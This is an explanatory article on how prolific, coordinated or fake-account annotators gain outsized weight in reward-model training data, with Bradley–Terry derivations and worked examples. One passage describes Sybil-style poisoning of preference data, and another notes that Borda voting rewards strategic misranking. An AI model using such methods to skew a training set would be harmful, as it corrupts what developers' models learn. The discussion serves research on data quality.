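# Over-representation of prolific or coordinated annotators in reward model training data

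## How human comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the outputs of another AI system, usually a chatbot. Developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to the answers. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each judgment is a comparison, and anyone whose judgments enter the training data is an annotator. Standard training gives every comparison the same weight, so an annotator who supplies more comparisons has more influence on what the chatbot learns to treat as a good answer.

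A small number of people can produce most of the comparisons used to train a reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid online tasks, chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers checked the quality of work from only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who together produced about 80% of the data.

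The researchers kept working with people from this group because they guessed that workers who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. They spot-checked the writing and kept a list of "select" workers for the rest of the project. The pool changed over time, and Anthropic also hired on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, so the figure probably describes the first round of recruitment better than the finished dataset. Still, the assistant learned what counts as a helpful reply largely from a very small number of people.

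### From a choice to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the RLHF pipeline into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes training on problems with checkable answers. Lambert says RLHF contributes mostly to style and to preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people differ on these, so it helps to know whose preferences were collected.

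The language model first generates two outputs for a prompt. In Anthropic's interface, the annotator wrote a message, read two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and then the conversation continued. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. For a separate dataset on harmful behaviour, annotators tried to provoke bad replies and chose the worse of the two.

Other projects asked annotators to do much more work per comparison. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI system to answer questions by searching the web. Their contractors spent around ten minutes on each pair of answers. They marked how well the references supported each claim, rated the answers on several scales, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. The researchers used only the overall verdict for training, and merged "much better" with "better". Bai and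 colleagues also recorded the strength of each preference, but they discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight. The reward model therefore receives little more than the direction of each judgment, however much care or expertise went into it.

The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To connect that number to human choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. For outputs A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), it gives

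P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap. With a gap of 0, the model predicts an even split. With a gap of 1, it predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

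Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. With N comparisons, the training loss is

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where the sum runs over all N comparisons. If the model already scores the chosen output 3 points above the rejected one, that comparison adds only about 0.05 to the sum. If the model has the pair the wrong way round by 3 points, the comparison adds about 3.05, and training pushes the scores to correct it. Where judgments conflict on the same pair, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of comparisons that went each way. That is a share of comparisons. It equals the share of people only if each person judged equally often.

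In the last step, the reward model replaces the human judge. The language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. A KL penalty, based on how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, keeps it from drifting too far. Nakano and colleagues' best system used the scores without reinforcement learning. It generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest.

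Bai and colleagues also repeated the cycle, updating their models about once a week and giving the new ones to the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were then choosing between replies that the pool's earlier choices had helped to shape. An over-represented preference can therefore affect which outputs appear in later comparisons, as well as which ones win.

Some developers leave out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons. The loss has the same form as the one above, except that the score of an output is β × log(π(output) / π_ref(output)), where π(output) is the output's probability under the model in training, π_ref(output) is its probability under the reference model, and β is a constant. The loss is averaged over the same comparisons. At any moment in training, some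 comparisons affect the model more than others, but the difference depends on how badly the model currently orders the pair, not on who judged it. Dropping the reward model therefore does not remove the problem of prolific annotators.

### The annotator is missing from the loss

Each record in the dataset of Rafailov and colleagues holds a prompt, a preferred output and a dispreferred one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) uses a prompt, two responses and a label for which one won. Neither format has a field for the annotator. Lambert's sample code computes the loss in one line, which ends by taking an unweighted mean. A company may well keep its annotators' names for payroll or quality checks, but shuffling those names at random across the dataset would not change the reward model.

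The annotators come back into view if one sorts the sum by person. Suppose there are m annotators and annotator j supplied n_j of the N comparisons. Then

Loss = Σ (n_j / N) × (average loss on annotator j's comparisons)

with the sum now running over people. Nothing has changed except the order of the terms. This is per-comparison weighting: every comparison counts the same, and an annotator's weight grows with the number supplied. Somebody who provides a tenth of the comparisons has a tenth of the weight, whether there are twenty annotators or two thousand. The alternative, per-person weighting, replaces n_j / N with 1/m, so that every annotator has the same total weight however many comparisons they supply. The two losses are identical if everyone judged equally often. They also lead to much the same reward model if the people who judge a lot have the same preferences as the people who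 judge a little and see similar material.

The right weighting depends on what the scores are supposed to mean. Sun and colleagues describe the usual interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model in RLHF, in which the model gives the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the population prefers output A to output B. Each output has a true value, and the annotator sees that value plus a personal bias and picks the output that looks better. The sigmoid formula requires assuming that the difference between the biases on the two outputs is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution in every comparison. This is a fair approximation when thousands of people judge a few pairs each, but it is much less plausible when one person judges thousands of pairs, because someone who likes long answers will keep liking them from one comparison to the next.

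Similarly, Bai and colleagues expect users to prefer a model with a higher reward at a predictable rate if those users are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". When training weights each comparison equally, workers count toward that distribution in proportion to the number of comparisons they submit, so the busiest workers make up most of it.

However, there is a case for weighting every comparison equally. Each one carries some information about a pair of outputs, and a practised annotator's thousandth judgment may be better than a newcomer's first. Reducing the weight of the most prolific annotators wastes some of the data the developer paid for. If annotators differ only by random error, equal weighting makes better use of the data.

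How much annotators differ varies with the task. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of the pairs they both judged. OpenAI's researchers agreed with the WebGPT contractors 74% of the time, after much more detailed instructions, and the contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. Some of this disagreement is noise that training averages out. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although the researchers suspected that the sample was a poor one. But averaging only removes errors that vary in direction, so it doesn't remove a habit that one prolific annotator repeats across thousands of comparisons.

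Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer more direct evidence that the make-up of the annotator pool matters. They argue that RLHF accepts too many assumptions without enough evidence, including the assumption that combining answers from people who disagree recovers a true signal. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Although they used harm ratings rather than comparisons and selected annotators for inconsistency rather than volume, the result shows that changing whose answers count can change the verdict on many items.

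Developers have already corrected this kind of imbalance for prompts. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, annotators ranked 4 to 9 outputs per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. The pairs from one prompt are highly correlated, and scattering them through the dataset caused the reward model to overfit. The developers therefore divided the loss for each prompt by its number of pairs, which, as Lambert explains, also stops prompts with many outputs from dominating. Comparisons from one person are plausibly correlated too, and dividing by n_j would apply the same operation to people instead of prompts. This requires storing an annotator identifier with each comparison.

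### Who the annotators are

Contractors go through the closest checks. For WebGPT, OpenAI first hired ten freelancers on Upwork. It then hired 46 people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and they supplied about three quarters of the data. Candidates did a paid trial of a few hours, and OpenAI paid by time worked, not by task. A vendor pool is a set of annotators whom a single data company recruits, instructs and checks.

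Crowdworkers take tasks from an open marketplace such as MTurk and are normally paid per task. Bai and colleagues found that their MTurk workers produced data much faster than the freelancers they paid by the hour. Workers paid per task earn more by judging more comparisons, so we should expect the number of judgments to vary widely between workers.

Unpaid volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from pairs of models. Sun and colleagues cite more than 1.7 million comparisons across 130 models. The site exists mainly to rank models, but votes of this kind can also serve as training data. The number of votes a visitor casts depends largely on their enthusiasm.

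Companies can collect comparisons from the users of their products. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users know best what they wanted from their own question, but nothing obliges them to choose carefully. The company cannot slip in test questions or ask for the same judgment twice. Cai and Li propose to generate the two responses with a stronger and a weaker model, estimate each user's attentiveness from how often that user picks the stronger model's response, and discard the users who seem to click at random. This method uses the user's identity only as a filter, so if an attentive user makes a thousand comparisons, all thousand still count.

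### Three forms of over-representation

The simplest form of over-representation is one person who annotates a great deal. This person may be entirely honest, and may be the best judge in the pool. If the developer has kept annotator identifiers, they can easily see the imbalance by counting comparisons per person, and remove it by weighting per person.

Many people who judge alike can affect the reward model as much as one prolific annotator, even if none of them submits an unusual number of comparisons. Two hundred contractors who follow one company's guidelines might each supply half a percent of the data and still favour the same style of answer. A coordinated group is several people or accounts that judge by a common plan, such as volunteers who agree in advance how to vote. Per-person weighting doesn't correct for this, because the people are real and each already has an ordinary share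 of the data. The developer also has to decide how much of the agreement is a problem, because people may judge alike simply because one answer is better.

In the remaining form, one actor opens many accounts to pose as many people, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If the purpose is to change what the model learns, it is also data poisoning, though the false comparisons enter the loss in the same way as an enthusiast's honest ones. Because the identifiers are part of the deception, a count of comparisons per account will look normal. Per-person weighting can make the problem worse, because someone who controls 100 of 1,000 accounts gets a tenth of the total weight even if each account has judged only one pair.

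## How unevenly comparisons are spread across annotators

Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data in at least one phase of Anthropic's early project. A few people also did a large part of the work for WebGPT, according to figures OpenAI published. Contributions to volunteer projects and public voting sites are very uneven too, but these draw on thousands of people, so one person usually has little weight.

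### WebGPT and Anthropic

Nakano and colleagues report that 56 contractors took part in WebGPT and that the top five provided around 50% of the data. That figure covers both comparisons between answers and demonstrations, in which contractors answered a question themselves by searching the web. Only the comparisons train the reward model. The project collected 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations, so if the 50% is a share of items, the top five produced about 13,900 of them. Their share of the comparisons would then be between about 36%, if they also wrote every demonstration, and about 64%, if they wrote none.

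It isn't obvious which workers Anthropic's 80% figure covers. Bai and colleagues list their steps in order. They invited US-based MTurk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification, then picked out the most prolific, and mention hiring on Upwork only after that. The figure therefore most likely refers to what the MTurk workers had produced when the researchers made their selection. They also report, in the same passage, that MTurk workers as a whole produced about 80% of the finished datasets. If the 20 kept the same share of the MTurk work until the end, they supplied about 64% of all the data (0.8 × 0.8). Their share may also have grown, since Anthropic kept working with the people it selected.

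Outsiders can't tell from the public release of Anthropic's preference dataset how unevenly comparisons are spread across annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares several open preference datasets. It lists Anthropic's at 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, but marks it as not broken down by annotator and gives the median number of comparisons per person as "Unknown".

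### The effective number of annotators

"The top five did half" and "the top 20 did 80%" are hard to compare, because each draws the line in a different place. The effective number of annotators puts the whole distribution into one figure. If annotator j supplied a share s_j of the comparisons, then

Effective number = 1 / Σ s_j²

where the sum runs over all annotators. With m annotators who all did the same amount, each share is 1/m, the squares add up to 1/m, and the effective number is m. Any inequality makes it smaller. Suppose that ten people take part, one does 55% of the work and the other nine do 5% each. The squares add up to 0.325, and the effective number is about 3. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

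Neither company published individual shares, so nobody outside can compute the exact value. However, an upper bound follows from assuming that the work was split as evenly as the published figures allow. For WebGPT, this means that the top five did 10% each and the other 51 contractors shared the remaining half equally:

5 × 0.10² + 51 × (0.50/51)² ≈ 0.055, and 1/0.055 ≈ 18

So 56 contractors amount to 18 equal ones at most. The real number could be much lower. If one of the five did nearly all of the group's work, it would be about 5. (These bounds again include the demonstrations.)

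For Anthropic's data, 20 people with 4% each contribute 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to the sum, and 1/0.032 is about 31. The annotators who share the other 20% can only add to the sum, so the effective number stays below about 31 however many of them there are. If the 20 supplied 64% of the finished data instead of 80%, the bound would rise to about 49, which is still a small group to define helpfulness for a general-purpose chatbot.

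The effective number takes account only of how much each person did. Twenty people who always agree still count as twenty.

### Volunteers and public votes

OpenAssistant was an open project to build a chatbot from volunteer work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. The tasks included writing prompts and replies, labelling them, and ranking replies from best to worst. The paper says that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and that some users may have entered data by automated means. It charts the distribution but doesn't state what share the power users contributed. The project merged several people's rankings for each set of replies, which limits a power user's influence on any one set but not the number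 of sets they can rank.

Kilcher and colleagues also say that uneven participation probably over-represents the values and interests of the most engaged users, but they did not test this. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. The researchers advertised the survey on the project's Discord channel, where active contributors were the most likely to see it, so the results may describe the busiest volunteers better than contributors as a whole.

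Visitors to 3D Arena, a public website, choose the better of two 3D objects that models generated from the same picture. The votes are used to rank the models, not to train a reward model, but they have the same form as RLHF comparisons. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. About 62% of users cast 10 votes or fewer, and 3.7% cast more than 50. Ebert concludes that participation is broad and that the site doesn't depend on a few "super voters".

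The 3.7% are about 300 people. Based on the published figures, they could have cast anywhere from 12% to about 65% of all votes.

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) studied its first four years and found that a small group of contributors gave a disproportionately large share of the ratings. They plot the distribution but don't give percentages. The programme does not simply add up ratings, so a contributor's share of ratings is not the same as their influence.

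Mohammadi and colleagues report that 227,702 people wrote 1.6 million notes, an average of about seven each, while a single account wrote 33,186, or 2% of the total. That account was probably automated. It wrote about cryptocurrency scams and linked only to one antivirus website. These links were enough to make the website the fourth most cited source in the English-language notes, because other contributors spread their citations over many sources.

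Chatbot Arena has collected far more votes than 3D Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,795,852 of its votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 from 491,867 identifiers, an average of fewer than four votes each. The identifiers are based on network addresses, so one person can have several identifiers, and several people can share one. Most of the analysis uses only votes on models that did not change over the period. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of these votes, and the 6% of identifiers seen over at least a month cast 29%.

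This distribution is very unequal. The method used for WebGPT gives an effective number of at most about 73,000, less than a fifth of the 398,059 identifiers that voted on unchanged models. That is still far larger than WebGPT's 18, and a skewed distribution gives individuals a lot of influence only if the group at the top is small.

### Whether repeated voting changes the verdicts

Prolific annotators might also judge differently because they have judged so much. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on this from Chatbot Arena, where voters can prefer either answer, declare a tie, or say that both are bad. For the same pair of unchanged models, votes cast under the same identifier became more likely to be "both are bad", by 1.9 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17%. After the researchers controlled for the number of earlier votes, the rise was still 1.5 points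 a month.

Practice on the site is therefore at most part of the explanation. Later newcomers were also more likely to choose "both are bad" in their very first vote. Chen and colleagues think that people's standards rose as AI models in general improved. They also found that, within the same month, voters with at least ten earlier votes chose "both are bad" 2.6 points more often than voters with fewer. This compares different people, so it may only mean that demanding people vote more.

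The study found little change in which answers people prefer, which is what matters most for a reward model. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. That result pools all voters, so prolific voters could have changed their preferences while others moved the opposite way.

### Why a few people do so much

Payment per task, which rewards speed, is the most obvious cause of this unevenness, but it can't be the only one. OpenAI paid its WebGPT contractors by the hour and still got half of its data from five people.

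Training costs probably help explain why comparisons were spread unevenly across WebGPT contractors. Each new contractor received a video and a long instruction document, and did a paid trial that the researchers checked by hand. It is cheaper to give more work to someone who already knows the task than to recruit and train someone new. Many people also leave early. When Nakano and colleagues surveyed their contractors, they left out anyone with fewer than 32 completed tasks to exclude those who had quit during or soon after the trial.

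Anthropic's selection process reinforced the imbalance because the researchers chose which workers to keep from among the most prolific. A careful worker who had done ten conversations had little chance of being noticed. This saved time sensibly, since checking 20 people covered most of the data, but it turned an early lead in volume into a lasting one. These workers also wrote the prompts. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric conversations, so the most prolific workers may have influenced the dataset's topics as well as which responses were preferred.

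Some volunteers enjoy the work more than others, and nobody limits how much they do. *The Wisdom of the Few?* (2015) examined three websites where users label music, photos or links. On the music site Last.fm, fewer than 7% of users made 80% of the annotations. The site's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person does everything, was about 0.90. OpenAssistant encouraged users to contribute more by awarding points for completed tasks and ranking users on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, although many of the points depended on how other users rated the work.

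Full-time employment also produces large individual contributions. Cai and Li remark that major AI companies employ teams of full-time annotators, but give no numbers. At WebGPT's pace of ten minutes per comparison, one full-time annotator would make around 10,000 comparisons a year, and a team of 20 could produce a dataset larger than Anthropic's 2022 release. This is only a calculation of what a small team could produce. We can't assume that annotators' shares in WebGPT and Anthropic's early data also hold for the data behind the models that companies sell today.

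### Spreading the work more evenly

A developer can avoid much of the imbalance by asking many people for a little work each. PRISM, an open preference dataset from 2024, has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 participants. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 6 conversations and 19 comparisons per person. The mean is about 18 comparisons, close to the median, as one would expect when each participant has a small quota. A group of very heavy contributors would normally pull the mean well above the median, as on 3D Arena, where the mean is nearly twice the median.

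Small quotas are expensive because more people have to be recruited and taught the task. At PRISM's rate, a dataset the size of Anthropic's would need about 9,000 people, and they would stop just as they were getting used to the work. Researchers who want to learn what an individual prefers also need more than 19 comparisons from that person.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, more comparisons than Anthropic's 2022 release. Annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each and a mean of about 65, and these averages show no sign that a small group dominated the dataset. The annotators completed training and attention tests, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

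Even when comparisons are split equally among annotators, the data misses preferences that people can't express by choosing among the available answers. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and its original answers, which came from 21 language models, and had an AI judge choose the answers closest to a particular set of values, such as traditional ones. Training on these choices barely changed the models because the answers were too similar. When they instead asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

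## How comparison counts become influence on the learned reward

An annotator's share of the comparisons matters only if it changes the trained reward model's scores. The Bradley–Terry loss gives the exact change for a single pair of answers.

### One pair of answers

Suppose that a dataset contains many comparisons of the same two answers, A and B, and that A won a share p of them. Write g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss on these comparisons is

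Loss(g) = −p × log sigmoid(g) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−g)

The first term covers the comparisons that A won and the second covers those it lost. Differentiating with respect to g gives

dLoss/dg = sigmoid(g) − p

which is the predicted share minus the observed share. The loss is smallest where the two are equal, and solving sigmoid(g) = p gives

g = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is known as the log-odds of p. A share of 50% gives a gap of 0, 60% gives 0.41, and 90% gives 2.20. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, work through the 60% case, with a population in which 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another. They draw a new person at random for each choice, so the share of comparisons matches the share of people.

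In a real dataset, p pools the judgments of people who did different amounts of work. If annotator j supplied n_j of the N comparisons and preferred A in a share p_j of them, then

p = Σ (n_j / N) × p_j

Nothing else about the annotators affects the gap.

### An example with 41 annotators

Suppose A and B are two styles of answer, such as long and short, that recur across many prompts. One annotator supplies 300 comparisons between them and prefers A in 90%. Forty others supply 10 comparisons each and prefer A in 40%.

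A wins 270 of the prolific annotator's comparisons and 160 of everyone else's, or 430 out of 700 (61.4%), which gives a reward gap of +0.465. A reward model trained in the standard way therefore scores A higher, even though 40 of the 41 people lean towards B. Per-person weighting instead averages the 41 preference rates, (0.90 + 40 × 0.40) / 41 = 41.2%, which gives a gap of −0.355 and puts B ahead.

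| Judgments used | Share preferring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| The forty others only | 40.0% | −0.405 |
| All 41, per-person weighting | 41.2% | −0.355 |
| All 41, per-comparison weighting | 61.4% | +0.465 |

Adding the prolific annotator moves the gap by 0.05 under per-person weighting and by 0.87 under per-comparison weighting. The prolific annotator contributes 43% of the data and each of the 40 others contributes 1.4%, so the effective number of annotators is 1 / (0.429² + 40 × 0.0143²), or about 5.2.

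Far fewer than 300 comparisons are enough to reverse the ranking. With 100, the prolific annotator would supply a fifth of the data and A would win exactly half of all comparisons (90 + 160 out of 500), so any more would put A ahead. An annotator who preferred A only 60% of the time would need 400 comparisons to produce the same tie. Influence therefore depends on how one-sided a person's judgments are as well as on how many they make.

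Many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). If each comparison counts as one vote, the recorded winner in the example switches from B to A once the prolific annotator passes 100 comparisons, and the reward model gets no indication that the vote was close.

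The reinforcement learning step can also magnify a small gap g. Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal outcome of this step implies that the odds of the chatbot producing A rather than B are multiplied by exp(k × g), where k is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. If a chatbot starts out producing A and B equally often, then with k = 1 it ends up producing A 61% of the time under per-comparison weighting and 41% under per-person weighting. With k = 10, the figures are 99% and 3%.

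### What each annotator contributes during training

Training reaches the fitted gap in many small steps. Sorting the derivative by annotator separates what each person contributes to a step:

dLoss/dg = Σ (n_j / N) × (sigmoid(g) − p_j)

Each term is a person's share of the data multiplied by the difference between the model's current prediction and that person's own preference rate. Training moves against the derivative, so negative terms push the gap up, in favour of A, and positive terms push it down.

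At the start of training in the example, the gap is 0 and the model predicts an even split. The prolific annotator's term is 0.429 × (0.5 − 0.9), or −0.171. Each of the others contributes 0.0143 × (0.5 − 0.4), or about +0.0014, for a total of +0.057. The prolific annotator's term is therefore 120 times as large in magnitude as any other individual's, because they made 30 times as many comparisons and their preference rate is four times as far from the prediction.

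As the gap grows, the prediction moves closer to the prolific annotator's 90% and further from the others' 40%, so the prolific annotator's push weakens and the others' push strengthens. The two cancel out at a prediction of 61.4%, where each side contributes 0.122.

Developers usually update the model on a small random batch of comparisons at a time. In a batch of 64 from this dataset, about 27 would come from the prolific annotator. Each of the other forty annotators would contribute slightly less than one on average.

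Even an annotator with no preference affects the result. If the prolific annotator had clicked at random, A would have won 310 of the 700 comparisons, and the gap would be −0.23. B would still score higher, as the other forty annotators prefer, but the gap would be only a little more than half the size that their judgments alone would produce.

### More than two answers

A chatbot can answer a prompt in countless ways, so a reward model has to place many answers on one scale. To describe the resulting order, researchers use a score from voting theory that is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda score is the probability that it wins against another answer drawn at random:

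Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by Borda score, provided that it has unlimited data and can give each answer any reward. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that extends the calculation for a single pair. If the reward of answer y rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to y's predicted win rate minus its actual win rate, averaged over its opponents. The two rates are therefore equal for every answer at the minimum. All answers face the same mix of opponents, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so answers with higher Borda scores must have higher rewards.

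A real reward model meets these conditions only roughly. It is trained on few comparisons of any one answer, and it uses the same parameters to score every answer. Still, in a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

The theorem doesn't specify whose preferences make up P, which Halpern and colleagues define as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training AI judges to predict how opinion is distributed, proves that the pooled share is an unbiased estimate of this probability if each label comes from an annotator drawn afresh from the population. This condition fails when a project lets people judge as much as they like, because a randomly chosen comparison is then more likely to come from a prolific annotator than from an occasional one. The Borda score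 then describes an electorate in which each person has one vote for every comparison they made. In the example, one person has 300 of the 700 votes.

With more than two answers, a prolific annotator can reverse the ranking of a pair without outvoting the others on that pair. In an example with a third answer, C, the prolific annotator always ranks the answers A, C, B from best to worst, while the other forty always rank them B, A, C. The prolific annotator still supplies 43% of the comparisons, now on every pair.

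Most people prefer B to A, and A beats B in only 43% of comparisons between the two. But everybody prefers A to C, while B beats C only 57% of the time because the prolific annotator puts B last. The Borda scores are (0.43 + 1) / 2 = 0.71 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.21 for C. The fitted model therefore scores A about 0.43 above B and predicts that A will win 61% of their comparisons.

Here, the prolific annotator needs only a third of the data to put A first, compared with half if A and B were the only answers. Under per-person weighting, B would win with a Borda score of 0.98 to A's 0.51. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting can reward people for misreporting their preferences. In this example, someone who wants A to win gains by placing B last, even if they think B is better than C.

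The Borda score also does not reflect how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, trained on feedback from customers who mostly come from high-income families. The high-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

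The same thing could happen with equal numbers of high-income and low-income students if the high-income students sent four times as much feedback. Weighting each student equally would then restore an even split, but it wouldn't reflect how much more the information is worth to one group. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

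They also tested how a real reward model learns from two conflicting sets of judgments. They trained one model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, one on its harmlessness comparisons, and one on a roughly equal mixture. They then gave the models pairs of replies, one safe and one "jailbroken", in which a trick prompt had led a chatbot to produce something harmful. The helpfulness model scored the jailbroken reply higher for 52% of prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the mixed model for 25%.

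The two sets of comparisons differ in their instructions rather than in how much each annotator worked, and the researchers did not vary their proportions. But the loss does not distinguish comparisons by instructions or annotator, so it would combine comparisons from two groups with different standards in the same way, giving the larger set more weight.

### Prompts that only one person has judged

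An annotator who supplies a small share of the whole dataset can supply a large share of the comparisons on one subject. Most pairs of answers receive few judgments. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, notes that PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. A reward model trained on such data must estimate how other people would have judged an item from their choices on similar items.

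Suppose 50 of the prolific annotator's 300 comparisons concern contract law, and nobody else judged prompts on that subject. These comparisons are 7% of the data but the only direct evidence about good answers on contract law. If the annotator prefers style A in 90% of them, a model that fits the subject separately will learn a gap of 2.20 there, compared with 0.465 over the whole dataset.

Per-person weighting would not change this result, because it multiplies the loss on all 50 comparisons by the same factor, which leaves the minimum where it was. The only way to find out whether other people would have disagreed is to collect their judgments.

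In practice, a reward model uses the same parameters for all subjects instead of fitting each one separately. Reducing an annotator's weight therefore does have some effect, because other annotators' preferences on other subjects then have more influence on how the model scores answers about contract law. That isn't always an improvement. If the prolific annotator is the only lawyer in the pool, the model may lose its best information on the subject.

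Shared parameters also carry preferences in the other direction. Xu and colleagues mention a simple reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose length is one of those features. If the lawyer prefers long answers because contracts need detail, each of those choices raises the weight on length, and the model will score long answers about cooking higher too. Other people's comparisons can pull the weight back down, but only slightly if few of them involve answers of different lengths.

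In this simple model, a comparison affects the weight on length in proportion to the difference in length between the two answers. An annotator who often compares very long answers with very short ones therefore has a disproportionately large influence on that weight for their share of the comparisons, while one who only compares answers of equal length has none.

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways a reward model must generalise: from judged answers to new answers, from the prompts in the dataset to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. If one person judged all the comparisons on a subject, the model bases all three on that person's opinions. A low error rate on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that the model generalises well if the same person judged those too.

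### When a high count does no harm

The 300 comparisons reverse the ranking in the main example because the person who supplied them has unusual preferences. The difference between the two ways of averaging is

pooled share − per-person share = Cov(n, p) / mean(n)

where n is how many comparisons each person made, p is how often they preferred A, and Cov is their covariance across annotators, which is positive if people who judge more also tend to prefer A more often. In the example it comes to 20.2 percentage points, the distance from 41.2% to 61.4%.

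The covariance is zero if everyone has the same preferences. If the prolific annotator had preferred A in 40% of cases, like the others, both averages would be 40% and the 300 comparisons would be useful extra data. The covariance is also zero if preferences vary but people with different preferences do the same amount of work on average. Comparison counts are harmful when they are informative, meaning that how much people annotate is correlated with what they prefer.

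Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem under the name "informative cluster size". *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives the example of a dental study in which patients with fewer teeth tend to have worse ones. An average over all teeth then suggests better dental health than an average over patients, because patients with healthier teeth tend to contribute more of them. Patients with no teeth are missing from both averages, just as people who never annotate are missing from the reward model however the developer weights the data.

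Neither average is wrong in itself. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) treats them as answers to different questions, one about the typical group and one about the typical member of a group. A company might prefer the second because, if heavy users have most of the conversations with a chatbot, giving them more weight could make the average conversation better. However, this argument supports weighting people by how much they use the product, which may be quite different from how many comparisons they submit. For paid annotators, the two are unrelated.

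Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, note that standard methods assume cluster size (here, the number of comparisons a person makes) is unrelated to the outcome. When that assumption is correct, methods that allow for a relationship are less precise. Averaging people equally, for example, gives someone with 10 comparisons as much influence as someone with 300, even though chance affects the first person's average much more.

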